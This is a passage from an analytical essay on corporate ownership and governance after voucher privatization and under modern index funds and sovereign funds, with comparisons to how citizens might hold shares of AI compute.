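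Ellerman, who worked at the World Bank, presented his paper as a devil's advocate's case, and he argued from how institutions work, without statistics. His example also counts only one year's fee, whereas a manager collects the fee every year. If the company kept the extra $100 of value for ten years, the manager would earn $9, which is still a small reward for a difficult job. Fitzsimmons reports a better objection from Frydman and colleagues, who surveyed the Russian funds. Companies that had come out of central planning were so badly run that even small changes could bring very large gains, so a small fraction of the gain might be worth pursuing. Fitzsimmons adds that a fund often could not sell a declining company's shares because there were so few buyers, so it had little choice but to try to improve the company.

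Fund managers' descriptions of their own business fit Ellerman's account better. The head of the fund group A-Invest said that 96% of its profits came from trading shares and 4% from the companies it held, although those companies took up 90% of its spending.

### Nobody supervised the funds

Ellerman's other argument is that the funds had a worse governance problem than the companies they were supposed to govern. Vouchers had raised the worry that a company with thousands of small shareholders would have nobody to keep its managers in check. The funds also had thousands of small shareholders, and the people who ran them worked for separate management companies under contract, not for the funds themselves. The reformers had moved the problem from the companies to the funds, where each manager controlled stakes in dozens of companies instead of running one.

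Weiss and Nikitin (1998), in *Performance of Czech Companies by Ownership Structure*, describe how little power investors had over fund managers. Nearly all the funds were closed-end funds, which do not buy back their shares, so an unhappy investor could leave only by selling to someone else. The manager lost nothing when that happened, because the money stayed in the fund and the fee depended on the fund's assets, not on its share price. Fund shares sold at the largest discounts in the world, often for less than half the value of the fund's assets. Voting by proxy required a notary, and most managers had long contracts. Until the second wave, managers at least had to look competent to attract new voucher points, but after it there were no more points to attract.

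One large investor removed the managers of a fund called Trend, but the fund had almost no assets left by the time the new managers gained control. Weiss and Nikitin report that nobody had attempted a hostile removal since. Borufka reports in *Former managers of investment funds found guilty of embezzlement* that a regional court later sentenced six former managers of Trend and another fund, Mercia, to two to three years in prison for embezzlement.

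The ability to leave would also matter if people pooled shares of compute. Few people could make good use of part of a data center, so many would probably assign their share to a manager, as most Czechs did with their points. If the share came as computing time each month, dissatisfied holders could assign the next month's time to someone else, and bad managers would lose business. People who instead held shares in a fund that owned the data center could be as stuck as the Czech investors were.

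### Tunneling

Czechs called the theft that followed tunneling, as though someone had dug a passage under a company and carried its assets away, and economists adopted the word. Weiss and Nikitin list the methods that a 1997 Finance Ministry report described:

- A manager signed a contract for the fund to deliver certain securities, with a large penalty for failure. He then failed on purpose, and the penalty found its way back to him.
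- He pushed up the price of a rarely traded share and sold it to the fund.
- He sold the fund's holdings to a buyer who promised to pay over as long as 30 years. The buyer resold them, passed the money on and declared bankruptcy.

Managers who did such things were often within the letter of Czech law at the time.

The best-known case is the Harvard fund group, which had attracted customers with its buy-back guarantee. By 1996 some of them were complaining. According to the bank Creditanstalt, Harvard's largest fund lost about 2% over a period in which its original portfolio would have gained 28%. Harvard answered that this comparison left out its share sales to Dingman. According to the law firm Milbank (2014), Kožený was diverting investors' money to shell companies in Cyprus. He moved to the Bahamas, which refused to extradite him. In 2010 a Prague court convicted him in his absence, sentenced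 him to ten years in prison, and ordered him to pay about $410 million to one of the funds, Harvardsky, and its 250,000 shareholders. According to Radio Prague International's *Supreme Court confirms jail sentence for Viktor Kožený*, the Czech Supreme Court later upheld his sentence and a nine-year sentence for his associate Boris Vostrý, and the damage came to about 16 billion crowns.

Company executives could also gather voucher shares without a fund. At the coal company MUS, they bought shares that citizens had received for vouchers until they could block major decisions. They then bid for the state's remaining shares in the name of a supposed Swiss investor, paying with money the mine had set aside to clean up environmental damage, according to bne IntelliNews' *Czech court jails former top executives over mine privatisation scandal*. In June 2023 a Prague court found that two former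 managers had cost the state more than 2 billion crowns and sentenced them to six and seven and a half years. The verdict was still open to appeal.

Most Czechs came to think that such cases were typical. Large majorities told pollsters that voucher privatization had served to enrich a few people at everyone else's expense. Šuterová tested this belief with daily share prices for 149 funds between 1993 and 1999. She assumed that an honestly run fund should do about as well as the stock market, allowing for its risk, and estimated for each fund

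*r* − *r*₀ = α + β(*m* − *r*₀) + ε,

where *r* is the fund's return, *m* the return on the Prague market as a whole, *r*₀ a safe interest rate and ε random variation. The coefficient β measures how strongly the fund moves with the market, and α is whatever return the market cannot explain. If a manager is draining a fund, α should be negative, or the fund should stop following the market. Most of the funds did follow it. Courts eventually found fraud at 27 of the 149, and 40% of those failed the model's assumptions, compared with 15% of the others. Šuterová concludes that tunneling was "an exception, not a rule".

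Her test can detect a fund that someone emptied while the rest of the market carried on, but it is much weaker at detecting theft from the companies that the funds owned. Those companies made up the market index, so if their controllers were draining many of them at once, the index would fall along with the funds, and the funds would appear to be doing normally. Her sample also leaves out funds that never traded publicly. And fraud at 27 of 149 funds is 18%, which most investors would not regard as rare. The evidence supports the narrower conclusion that most managers probably did not loot their funds, but a large minority did, and investors had no reliable way to tell which was which.

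Better law seems to have helped, though it came six years after citizens first handed over their points. In 1998 Parliament pushed the closed-end funds to open up and limited each fund to 11% of any one company, according to Euromoney's *Czech Republic*. Šuterová finds that most funds' returns changed that year. Their prices became steadier and they performed better relative to the market, which she attributes to greater trust.

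### Who controlled the companies, and how they did

After the bidding ended, owners swapped shares on a large scale, mostly in 1995 and 1996, in what Czechs called the third wave. Funds traded large blocks directly with one another, away from the exchange and often at undisclosed prices, to turn many small holdings into a few large ones. *Corporate ownership, control and performance in firms after privatization* (Hanousek, Kočenda and Svejnar, 2007) traces the resulting ownership in well over a thousand medium and large companies from 1996 to 1999. On average, the largest owner held 46% of a company. One owner had an outright majority in 38% of the observations, and no owner held as much as a tenth in only about 1%.

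Investment funds were no longer the main owners, either. A fund was the largest shareholder in 16% of the observations, and another Czech industrial company was the largest in 48%. Some of those companies may once have been funds, since managers with enough votes could convert a fund into an industrial holding company and escape the rules for funds. Four years after millions of people had received equal numbers of voucher points, almost every company had one shareholder with a large block.

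Researchers disagree about whether this made companies better run. Fitzsimmons reviews five studies and concludes that the funds did improve companies, because four of the five point that way. One of them, by Claessens, Djankov and Pohl, covered about 700 Czech companies and found that those with bank funds among their owners were more profitable and more highly valued. Weiss and Nikitin object that the funds knew more than ordinary citizens during the bidding and probably picked the better companies. They measured changes in performance instead, and found that concentrated ownership helped only when the large owner was not a fund. But they had to cut their sample from about 750 companies to 125, which removed many of the companies in which a fund was the largest shareholder. Fitzsimmons also argues that the banks' funds deserve a better rating than the banks receive in one of the studies,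 partly because he thinks the state privatized the Czech banks fairly quickly. But the state still held large stakes in Komerční banka and Česká spořitelna in 1998.

The study by Hanousek and colleagues is harder to fault, because it is much larger, measures changes, and uses information from before privatization to correct for how owners chose companies. They found that most kinds of private owner did no better than the state. The clearest exception was foreign industrial companies with a controlling stake, whose sales grew faster. In a related paper, *Ownership and Firm Performance after Large-Scale Privatization*, Kocenda and Svejnar found that Czech private owners reduced sales and labor costs without increasing profits. Czech citizens lost their influence over companies and, in most cases, did not get better-run ones, whereas Russia's oil companies at least produced much more oil after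 outsiders took control of them.

### Poland's National Investment Funds

Poland tried to avoid these problems by having the state create the funds. Kyn described an early version of the idea, in which the government would divide state property equally among about ten funds and give every citizen an equal share in each. Everyone would own the same tiny part of thousands of companies, and nobody would lose everything by choosing badly. Kyn thought a scheme run by officials would arouse little interest.

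Poland launched a smaller program in 1995, with 512 companies and 15 National Investment Funds. In each company, one "lead" fund received 33% of the shares, the other 14 funds together received 27%, workers got 15%, and the Treasury kept 25%. For a small fee, adults could collect a certificate and sell it or exchange it for one share in each fund. Most collected it, despite Kyn's doubts. They did not choose companies or funds, whereas Czech investors picked their own portfolios (Yusupová 2006, *Information Asymmetry, Share Mispricing and the Coordination Problem*).

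The Polish state did much more to direct the pool, at least at first. It set up the funds, decided which companies each would lead, and chose the first supervisory boards. Outside firms, many of them partnerships between Western and Polish banks and consultants, managed the funds' holdings under contract. Because a lead fund started with a third of a company's shares, it could influence the company without first spending years buying out other shareholders.

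The Polish managers also had a stronger incentive than their Czech counterparts. According to Weiss and Nikitin, they were due to receive 15% of the fund's assets after ten years, besides an annual fee. In Ellerman's example, a manager whose lead fund held 33% of a company would eventually receive about $5 of a lasting $100 gain, plus the annual fee. A Czech manager could earn 40 cents a year from the same gain at the legal limits, though the Polish manager had to wait a decade for the $5.

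Ellerman, writing within a few years of the launch, judged that the Polish funds had still not met expectations. Each fund had too many companies to oversee, its managers were too far from the factories, and most of them were financial analysts, lawyers and accountants who had never worked in industry. The funds' shares began trading in Warsaw in 1997, and financial investors soon bought large blocks of them. Polish citizens had started with equal holdings in every fund, but those who sold their certificates or shares lost their say in who ran the funds.

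## Small shareholders and large fund managers in Britain and the United States

In Russia and the Czech Republic, the people who ran companies and funds could cheat small owners because courts and regulators did little to stop them. Britain and the United States protect shareholders much better, and both brought millions of ordinary savers into the stock market. A small number of professional managers still ended up with a large part of the votes, mostly not through theft but because many of the new owners sold their shares and others saved only through funds.

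### How Britain sold British Telecom and British Gas

Margaret Thatcher's Conservative government sold just over half of British Telecom (BT), the state telephone company, in November 1984. A share cost 130p, but buyers had to pay only 50p at first. The economist John Kay recalls in *How the market proved no panacea for BT* that large investors thought the company dull, while an advertising campaign won over small ones.

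The public sent in more than 2 million applications for 1,000 million shares. According to Hansard (1984), the official record of Parliament, the government favored small applications. People who asked for 200 or 400 shares got all of them. Those who asked for 800 got 500, and those who asked for 1,200 got 600. Larger applicants got 800, except those who asked for more than 100,000, who got none.

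When trading began, the part-paid shares sold for 95p. A person with 400 shares had paid £200 and could sell them for £380. The Labour opposition said the government had given away £1,350 million, or £30 million for each penny of the 45p gain. Geoffrey Pattie, the minister in charge, replied that commentators had called the price fair when the government set it. Anthony Nelson, a Conservative member of Parliament, welcomed the sale but expected many of the new owners to sell to institutions within weeks.

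The public bought 1,000 million BT shares, a third of those sold and a sixth of the company. Each penny on the share price raised £30 million, so the government must have sold about 3,000 million shares, half of BT's roughly 6,000 million. Institutions got more than the public. The government initially placed 55% of the British part of the offer with over 2,000 institutions, which promised to buy any shares the public left, according to Hansard (1985). Of the 2.14 million buyers whose allocations ministers listed in Hansard (1985), almost 99% received 800 shares or fewer, which gave each of them at most one vote in 7.5 million.

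Two years later the government sold almost all of British Gas at 135p a share, on terms that favored the public more. The public would start with 1,615 million of about 4,026 million shares. If people asked for at least twice that number, the government would cut the portions for institutions and foreign investors and raise the public's to 64%, according to Hansard (1986). People asked for 6,600 million. The minister reported in Hansard (1986) that everyone who applied correctly got something, but a member of the public who wanted 5,000 shares received 1,200, and an applicant through the special scheme for gas customers received 1,400.

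### How many buyers sold

Hansard's *British Telecom shares* (1985) reports that about 400,000 of BT's 2.15 million buyers had sold their shares within roughly five months, although the government had promised bonus shares to people who kept theirs for three years. Other companies lost a larger proportion of their small shareholders. The table shows the number of shareholdings in each company, which ministers gave in Hansard (1992), and the public's portion of each sale, from a later answer in Hansard.

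| Company | Date of sale | Public's part of the shares sold | Shareholdings at the sale | Shareholdings later | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BT | November 1984 | 34% | 2.14 million | 1.65 million (November 1985) | 23% |
| British Gas | December 1986 | 64% | 4.41 million | 2.29 million (March 1991) | 48% |
| British Airways | February 1987 | 47% | 1.20 million | 0.31 million (May 1990) | 74% |
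| Rolls-Royce | May 1987 | 42% | 1.99 million | 0.74 million (December 1989) | 63% |
| BAA (airports) | July 1987 | 52% | 2.19 million | 0.80 million (June 1990) | 63% |

The numbers are only a rough guide to how many people owned shares, because some held them jointly. Most of the selling came early. In their first five months, British Gas lost 1.3 million holdings and British Airways lost more than 60% of its holdings. BT's number of holdings rose to 2.9 million, but only after the government sold another 27.5% of the company in November 1991.

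Nobody tricked these people into selling, and they got a good price. Russians had often sold their vouchers for less than $10, while a BT buyer who sold at once nearly doubled his first payment. In both countries, though, the seller gave up his vote for good. If a government gave people compute they could sell, many would probably take the cash too, especially if they had no use for a chip. But under a monthly grant, a person who sold January's computing time would still receive February's.

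### More shareholders with a smaller part of the market

By 1987 about 20% of the British population owned shares, up from 7% ten years earlier (Financial Planning Today, *British Gas shares worth thousands after 25 years*, 2011). But the proportion of the market owned by individuals had long been falling. In 1963 they owned 54% of British quoted shares by value (Office for National Statistics, *Ownership of UK quoted shares*, 2022). By 1991 pension funds and insurers owned 52.1% (Stapleton, *Insurance and pension fund ownership of UK shares drops to record low*), which left 47.9% for all other owners, including individuals and foreigners.

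A small example shows how both trends could happen at once. A hypothetical country of 100 people has a stock market with 1,000 shares. Seven people own 50 shares each, or 35% of the market, and pension funds own the rest. The government then sells a state company with 100 shares. Thirteen newcomers buy three each, and the pension funds buy the other 61. Each of the original seven also sells ten shares to the pension funds. The number of individual shareholders has risen from seven to 20, but individuals now own 319 of 1,100 shares, or 29%.

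The real newcomers had similarly small holdings. More than half of all personal shareholders owned stock in only one company, and the average holding was worth around £1,000, according to The Independent's *Why Sid could never win*. Meanwhile, millions of workers were saving for retirement through pension funds, whose managers bought shares on their behalf.

Individuals' share of the market fell to 10.2% in 2008, the lowest on record at the time, according to ONS. It recovered to 13.3% in 2018, slipped to 10.8% in 2022 and stood at 11.6% at the end of 2024, the latest year in ONS's *Ownership of UK quoted shares* (2026). ONS changed its methods several times, and between 1998 and 2008 it reused its 1997 estimates of who owned the shares in pooled accounts, so changes of one or two percentage points mean little. The fall from 54% to about 12% is far too large to be a result of these methods.

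The proportion of British shares held by British pension funds and insurers also fell, from 45.7% in 1997 to 1.5% in 2024, according to Actuarial Post's *Insurer and pension investment in stocks sinks*. ONS's *Ownership of UK quoted shares* (2023) suggests this happened because companies expected better returns abroad and because an accounting rule from 2000 made pension deficits visible, which pushed pension funds toward safer bonds. Overseas investors replaced the pension funds and insurers, and owned a record 58.8% in 2024. Many of those investors are American funds. At the end of 2020, North American unit trusts (the British name for mutual funds) held £316 billion of British shares, compared with £261 billion held by British individuals.

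### Who votes the shares in an index fund

An index fund buys shares in every company on a published list, in proportion to each company's market value. The best-known list, the S&P 500, covers about 500 large American companies. If one company makes up 5% of the list's total value, the fund puts $5 of every $100 into it. The fund needs no analysts to choose shares, so it can charge very low fees. A fund with ten times the money costs little more to run, so the largest managers can charge the least and attract more savers.

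A teacher who puts $10,000 into such a fund has $500 in that company. She receives her part of its dividends and gains, but the fund owns the shares, so the company sends the ballot to the fund. The firm that manages the fund casts all the votes, usually under a single policy written by its own staff. Few savers would want to study the ballots of 500 companies every year, and for most of the industry's history those who did had no way to vote. *Stewardship Theater* (2022), a law review article, argues that managers' authority to vote is "a privilege, not a right" and that regulators should make them ask savers for their views.

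Czech investors could often leave a bad fund only by selling at less than half the value of its assets. The American teacher can sell at close to full value on any trading day. This protects her money but gives her little more say in how votes are cast, because the next index fund will also vote on her behalf.

### From a fifth of the shares to a quarter of the votes

Three firms, Vanguard, BlackRock and State Street, run most of the money in American index funds. Together they own about a fifth of the average large American company, but they cast about a quarter of the votes, because they nearly always vote and many other shareholders do not. Oxford Law Blogs (2020) gives these averages:

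| Manager | Shares owned | Votes cast |
|---|---|---|
| Vanguard | 8.4% | 10.6% |
| BlackRock | 7.3% | 9.0% |
| State Street | 4.4% | 5.4% |
| All three | 20.1% | 25.0% |

Take a company with 1,000 shares. The three firms own 201 and vote them all. Other investors own 799 but vote only about 603 of them. The meeting counts 804 votes, and the three firms' part is

201 / (201 + 603) = 25%.

A quarter of the votes is enough to decide many contests. If the three firms vote together, a proposal they support needs only a third of the other votes to pass, while one they oppose needs two thirds. They set their policies separately and sometimes disagree, so these figures show the most influence they could have.

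Bebchuk and Hirst (2019), in *The Specter of the Giant Three*, also estimated that the three firms cast about 25% of the votes at S&P 500 companies, and projected from past trends that this could reach 40% within two decades. If other investors kept voting at the same rate, the three would need about a third of all shares to cast 40% of the votes. A proposal they supported would then need only a sixth of the other votes to pass. The projection assumes that index funds keep growing as they have, and it will overstate the three firms' power if savers or regulators take away some of their votes.

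John Coates, a Harvard law professor, named the danger the "problem of twelve" in a 2018 paper. He expected that about twelve people would soon have practical power over most American public companies through their positions at a few giant fund managers. This concentration arose legally and without a plan, as millions of savers chose cheap, sensible funds.

The same funds hold shares in all five hyperscalers, but the three index managers have less influence over Google and Meta because the founders of those companies hold special shares with ten votes each, which give them more votes than the managers have.

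### Whether the managers use their votes

Lucian Bebchuk and Scott Hirst worry about the three firms' size, but they also think the firms do too little with it. According to a summary of their evidence in Agenda (2019), a publication for company directors, the three firms submitted no shareholder proposals between 2008 and 2017 at any company in the Russell 3000, an index that covers nearly the whole American market. They also made no Schedule 13D filings, which an investor with more than 5% of a company must normally make if it wants to influence who controls it.

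Their fees help explain this. Suppose Vanguard's funds own 8.4% of a company and charge savers 0.05% a year. If Vanguard's staff found a way to raise the company's value by $100, the funds would gain $8.40, and Vanguard's yearly fees would rise by

$100 × 0.084 × 0.0005 = $0.0042,

or less than half a cent. The Czech fund manager in Ellerman's example earned 90 cents, and Ellerman thought even that was too little. Rival index funds that own the same company would gain as well, without doing any of the work. A manager that offended executives might also lose business, since companies choose the firms that run their employees' retirement plans.

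Recent votes fit this account. *Activist investors are losing the Big Three* (Goswami, 2025) reports that in 2025 Vanguard supported 8.6% of the candidates whom dissident investors nominated for the boards of Russell 3000 companies, State Street 11% and BlackRock 14%. *US Proxy-Voting Trends*, by the investment research firm Morningstar, examined 6.2 million votes by funds at more than 500 companies. It found that the ten largest managers, including these three, backed company management more often than the next 40 did in each year from 2023 to 2025.

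The three firms do sometimes oppose a company's management. In 2021 they supported a challenge to the oil company Exxon by Engine No. 1, a little-known hedge fund that wanted new directors. Executives also have to consider the three firms' votes before any contest begins. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance (2025) advises companies to learn how their main shareholders have voted, because one or a few investors can decide a close contest.

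The evidence suggests that the votes of dispersed savers now mostly strengthen company managers. Managers in Russia had to press workers for their votes or buy their shares, but an American chief executive usually gets the index funds' support with no more than a routine meeting. The three firms have a lot of power over any one company but mostly don't use it, which benefits executives.

### Airlines, coal and shared owners

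Large index managers might also weaken competition without giving any orders. If the same funds own large stakes in most of the big airlines, a price war moves money from one of their holdings to another, or to passengers. Airline managers who care about their shareholders might then compete less.

José Azar, Martin Schmalz and Isabel Tecu tested this in a 2018 study of American air routes. They started from a standard measure of concentration, the sum of the squared market shares of the airlines on a route, and added a term for shared owners:

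Σ *s*ⱼ² + Σ *s*ⱼ*s*ₖ*w*ⱼₖ,

where *s*ⱼ is the market share of airline *j*, the second sum covers every pair of different airlines (counted in both directions), and *w*ⱼₖ is the weight that airline *j* would put on airline *k*'s profits if it served its own shareholders. If two airlines split a route equally and have no owners in common, the measure is 0.5. If their owners are identical, every *w* is 1 and the measure rises to 1, the same as for a monopoly. The three economists found that fares rose on routes where this added term rose, and estimated that shared ownership made tickets about 3% to 7% more expensive.

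Other economists dispute the result. The added term combines the airlines' market shares with their ownership, and market shares can change along with fares for reasons unrelated to funds, such as a surge in demand for one airline. In 2022 Patrick Dennis, Kristopher Gerardi and Carola Schenone separated these parts and found that the link with fares came from the market shares, not from the parts that measure ownership and control. A 2017 study by Pauline Kennedy, Daniel O'Brien and colleagues also found no evidence that shared owners raised fares. The objection about market shares is strong because it bears directly on what the first study measured. Shared owners may still reduce competition somewhat, but the airline data are weak evidence for this.

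Texas and other Republican-led states took the same theory to court, accusing the three firms of using their stakes in coal companies to cut output and raise energy prices. In February 2026 Vanguard settled with 13 states for $29.5 million, according to Kelley Drye's *Vanguard Settles 13-State ESG Antitrust Suit* (2026). It promised not to direct companies' business strategies, threaten to sell its stakes to influence them, nominate directors or submit shareholder proposals. At least the last of these promises changed little, since Vanguard had submitted no proposals in the decade that Bebchuk and Hirst studied. The case against BlackRock and State Street continues. In November a federal judge narrowed it but kept claims by Iowa and Nebraska on behalf of electricity consumers, according to Jarvis's *BlackRock, State Street Get State AG Coal Suit Trimmed* (2026).

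### Letting savers choose how their shares vote

All three managers now let some investors decide how their part of a fund votes. BlackRock began in 2022 with large institutions and later added some individual savers. According to BlackRock, investors with $923 billion were using its program by the end of June 2026. That was 23% of the $3.96 trillion eligible and about 10% of all the money in its index share funds. Large clients can write their own voting policy or vote company by company, while others pick a ready-made policy.

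Vanguard's program, which began in 2023, is a better test of what ordinary savers want. The number of participants rose from 82,000 in 2025 to 507,000 in 2026, and their assets from $9 billion to $151 billion, according to Vanguard (2026). But they held less than 4% of the roughly $4 trillion that was eligible. Vanguard (2026) had put the number of eligible investors at 22 million in February, so roughly one in 43 took part. The company plans to extend the program to all its American share index funds in 2027.

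Vanguard's participants do not vote on individual questions. They choose one of five policies, and those who chose in 2026 divided their assets like this:

- 38% followed the recommendations of each company's board.
- 28% left the decision to the fund's usual policy.
- 22% took a policy from Egan-Jones, a voting adviser, that focuses on investors' wealth.
- 12% took a policy on environmental and social questions from Glass Lewis, another adviser.
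- 1% copied the votes of other shareholders.

Two thirds of the assets went to company boards or back to the fund, and about a third to policies from outside advisers. Three years earlier, 45% had gone to the environmental and social policy and 17% to the boards. The early participants were few and probably unusual, so the change reflects who joined more than savers changing their minds.

Another intermediary often makes the choice for investors. Nearly 80 employers or other sponsors of retirement plans take part in Vanguard's program, and their plans cover more than a million people, most of whom probably made no choice themselves. BlackRock's 16 ready-made policies come from three advisers: Egan-Jones, Glass Lewis and Institutional Shareholder Services (ISS). An investor who leaves the policy of BlackRock, one of the three large managers, usually moves her vote to one of these advisers.

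These programs suggest that if people received compute and could decide how to use it, most would probably accept the provider's default, and whoever wrote that default would direct most of the chips. People would have a stronger reason to make choices about compute than about shareholder votes, because they could use the compute or rent it out and see the result, whereas one saver's vote almost never changes an election.

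### The campaign to make index managers vote less

American regulators and politicians spent 2025 and 2026 trying to reduce the influence of fund managers and voting advisers, mostly in response to votes on environmental and social questions. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets, to review its rules on the advisers, according to Mayer Brown's *New Proxy Advisor Developments* (2026). The bank JPMorgan said it would replace the advisers with an AI system that would study more than 3,000 company meetings and recommend votes. In 2026 the SEC sued the voting adviser ISS, and in November a court ordered the firm to hand over voting data and clients' identities, according to Bloomberg's *SEC urges BlackRock, Vanguard, State Street to advise clients on proxy votes* (2026).

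The three managers had already begun dividing their voting staff and policies in 2025, which makes it harder for them to act as a bloc. Companies and challengers now find contests harder to predict and more often settle them in private. EIN Presswire's *2026 Proxy Season Trends* (2026) reports that activist investors won 41 of their 45 new board seats in the first quarter of 2026 through settlements.

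On December 2, 2026, the SEC told managers of index funds that they need not vote at all if their clients agree. They may also abstain, vote only on some matters, copy other shareholders' votes or let savers choose how to vote, according to National Law Review's *SEC Supplements Proxy Voting Guidance for Investment Advisers*. A manager that keeps the votes must still use them in its clients' best interests.

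If the managers pass the choice to savers, more people will direct the votes. If the managers instead stop voting or copy other shareholders' votes, savers gain no influence and the largest owner who still votes gains the most. In the company with 1,000 shares, suppose the founder owns 200 and votes them. The founder has 25% of the 804 votes cast while the three index managers vote, and 33% of the 603 cast if they stop. Copying has the same effect, because the managers' votes then split exactly as everyone else's do.

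## Funds held for citizens in Norway, Alaska and Sweden

Many Russians and Britons gave up their votes when they sold their shares, and many Czechs and Americans left theirs to fund managers. A government can prevent such sales by keeping the assets itself and giving citizens only the income, or public services paid for with it. Norway and Alaska have done this with oil money for decades. In the 1980s Sweden tried a more ambitious version, which gave employee representatives votes in companies. Someone still has to choose such a fund's investments, cast its votes and decide who gets the money.

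### Norway's oil fund

Norway has the world's largest sovereign wealth fund, a state-owned fund that invests public money in shares and other assets. Its official name is the Government Pension Fund Global, but Norwegians call it the oil fund because the state has paid its oil and gas revenue into it since 1996. The fund was worth 22,014 billion kroner on September 30, 2026, according to *Negativ avkastning for oljefondet i tredje kvartal* (2026), by the public broadcaster NRK. That is about $2.3 trillion, or roughly $410,000 for each of the country's 5.6 million people.

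Norwegians cannot withdraw this money individually, but it reaches them through the state budget. A government guideline ties spending to the fund's expected return after inflation, which the finance ministry estimates at 3% a year. Three percent of the September total is about 660 billion kroner, or some $12,000 a person, and the ministry wants withdrawals in a normal year to stay well below that. Transfers from the fund will still pay for about 27% of the 2026 budget, according to the Norwegian Ministry of Finance's *Executive summary*.

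The central bank, Norges Bank, runs the fund through Norges Bank Investment Management (NBIM). NBIM's *Statens pensjonsfond utland Årsrapport 2025* identifies the Norwegian people as the owners, represented by the government and parliament. Parliament decides the main principles, and the Ministry of Finance writes a mandate that sets which market indexes NBIM follows and how far it may depart from them. The fund therefore works much like a large index fund, with about 70% of the money in shares and most of the rest in bonds.

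The mandate also caps the fund's holding at 10% of the voting shares of any listed company, apart from property companies. But the fund owns only about 1.5% of the world's listed shares, spread across about 7,100 companies, according to Hindustan Times' *World's largest sovereign wealth fund loses $30 billion in Q3*. Orth, in *Norwegischer Staatsfonds schmeißt Big-Tech raus*, puts its stakes in Nvidia and Microsoft at 1.26% each at the end of 2025. Norwegians therefore already have rights to income from the companies that make and own much of the world's AI compute, but they have almost no control over that compute.

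NBIM casts the Norwegian fund's votes, and citizens cannot instruct it. *Norweski gigant pod ostrzałem. Najsłynniejszy fundusz świata blokował rozwój?* (Moja Norwegia, 2026) reports on NRK's examination of those votes at more than 800 technology companies. The fund backed 89.8% of the proposals from company boards and opposed 54.6% of those from other shareholders. It voted more than 400 times against proposals on climate, privacy and children's safety online. Carine Smith Ihenacho, who oversees the fund's voting, answered that boards know their companies best and that shareholders' proposals are sometimes too detailed or serve narrow interests. The fund also argued that it has only one vote in a hundred, but Amnesty replied that 1% of the largest technology companies is a big holding.

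The first percentage means little, because most board proposals are routine, such as reappointing an auditor. The second is more informative, but the fund could still have supported up to 45% of other shareholders' proposals. A member of parliament from the right-wing Progress Party said politicians should stay out of individual investment decisions. Mímir Kristjánsson, of the left-wing Reds, replied that every such vote is political, whatever the fund says about it.

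### The suspension of Norway's ethical exclusions

Parliament adopted ethical criteria for the fund in 2004, which have kept it from investing in companies such as makers of nuclear weapons. Until late 2025, an independent Council on Ethics investigated companies, sometimes for years, and recommended exclusions to Norges Bank's board, which usually agreed. Once the fund had sold its shares, the council published its full reasoning, which other investors also used, according to MyJoyOnline's *Norway's wealth fund set to overhaul ethical rules after US scrutiny*.

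In the summer of 2025, Norway's fund sold its shares in several Israeli companies and in Caterpillar, an American company whose bulldozers Israel was using in Gaza and the occupied West Bank. The US State Department protested. More than half of the fund's assets are in the United States, but the Norwegian government denied that fear of an American reaction motivated its next step.

Jens Stoltenberg, the finance minister, gave a different reason in a speech on October 23. According to IPE, a magazine for pension investors, he said that the council was investigating several technology companies, and that a United Nations investigator had named Microsoft, Amazon and Google's parent company, Alphabet, in a report on the occupied Palestinian territories. He argued that a fund that could not own the world's largest companies could hardly remain a global index fund.

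Twelve days later parliament suspended the exclusions. The Norwegian Ministry of Finance's *The Government Follows Up on the Parliament's Decision Regarding the Ethical Framework* (2025) sets out the temporary rules. The council still looks for companies that break the guidelines, but it passes their names to Norges Bank, which can talk to the companies, vote against their boards or sell within its ordinary mandate. The council no longer publishes these assessments, according to the Council on Ethics' *The Council's activities, 2015–2025*. By October 2026 the fund had made no ethical divestments for almost a year.

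Stoltenberg had grounds to worry about size. In mid-2026 technology companies made up about 32% of the fund's shares and 23% of the whole fund, up from 14% in 2021, according to Observer's *Norway Oil Fund CEO Nicolai Tangen Pushes Back on Tech Caps* (2026). The central bank's governor and Tangen, who heads NBIM, advised the ministry against capping individual companies or sectors. His deputy said the concentration reflected the market, not a position the fund had taken.

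Norges Bank has also estimated that the fund would have earned 533 billion kroner less from 2012 to 2025 if it had excluded Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft, according to Dagens PS's *Förslaget*. That is about 2.4% of the fund's value in September 2026, a loss Norway could have borne. These companies did unusually well in those years, so the estimate is a poor guide to the cost of a future exclusion.

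A committee under Svein Gjedrem, a former governor of the central bank, delivered its proposals on October 15, 2026. Under the proposals, the council would keep assessing companies but could no longer recommend excluding them, according to NHH's *Norges Bank could take on greater responsibility for Oil Fund ethics* (2026). Norges Bank would decide how to respond, normally trying to influence a company before selling its shares, and the reasons for exclusions would stay public. The fund could also invest in nuclear weapons makers from allied countries that are recognized nuclear powers under the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

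Svein Richard Brandtzæg, who leads the council, said he would resign if the government adopted the plan, according to *El líder del Consejo Ético que controla al fondo petrolero noruego amenaza* (ABC Color, 2026). He argues that an independent body with open procedures had kept politics out of the exclusions. The Progress Party disagrees. One of its members of parliament said the fund should secure the welfare of future generations, not serve as an instrument of foreign policy, according to *Oil Fund ethics review stirs up a storm* (Norway's News in English, 2026). The Norwegian Ministry of Finance shares part of this concern and warns in *The Government Pension Fund 2026* (2026) that others may see the fund as an expression of Norwegian foreign policy. The public can comment until January 15, 2027, according to *Norvegia, il fondo sovrano cede alle pressioni statunitensi* (Valori), and the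 government plans to put its own proposal to parliament in the spring.

Brandtzæg has the stronger case on openness, because the public could check the council's published reasoning but can't check NBIM's private conversations with companies. His opponents are right that exclusions had become hard to separate from relations with the United States. The dispute also shows a general difficulty with the state as shareholder. Norway relies on the fund for more than a quarter of its budget, and the fund relies heavily on a few American technology companies. The fund's stakes gave Norway little influence over those companies, but the companies' large share of the fund gave Norwegian politicians a reason to relax their own rules.

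### Alaska's yearly payment

Alaska pays its citizens directly. In 1976 voters amended the state constitution to put at least a quarter of the state's royalties and other mineral income into a Permanent Fund. The state may invest the principal but cannot spend it without another amendment. The Alaska Supreme Court's *Wielechowski v. State of Alaska* (2017) describes the fund as a way to save for the future and prevent wasteful spending of the large oil revenues that Alaskans expected. The governor appoints the trustees of the state corporation that manages the fund's investments and votes its shares.

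The legislature decided in 1980 to pay part of the fund's income to residents, with more for those who had lived in Alaska longer. The US Supreme Court rejected that plan as unequal treatment. Since 1982 everyone who has lived in the state for the whole qualifying year, with some exceptions, has received the same amount. The first payment was $1,000. The law sets the payment as

*D* = 0.5 × 0.21 × (*Y*₁ + *Y*₂ + *Y*₃ + *Y*₄ + *Y*₅) / *R*,

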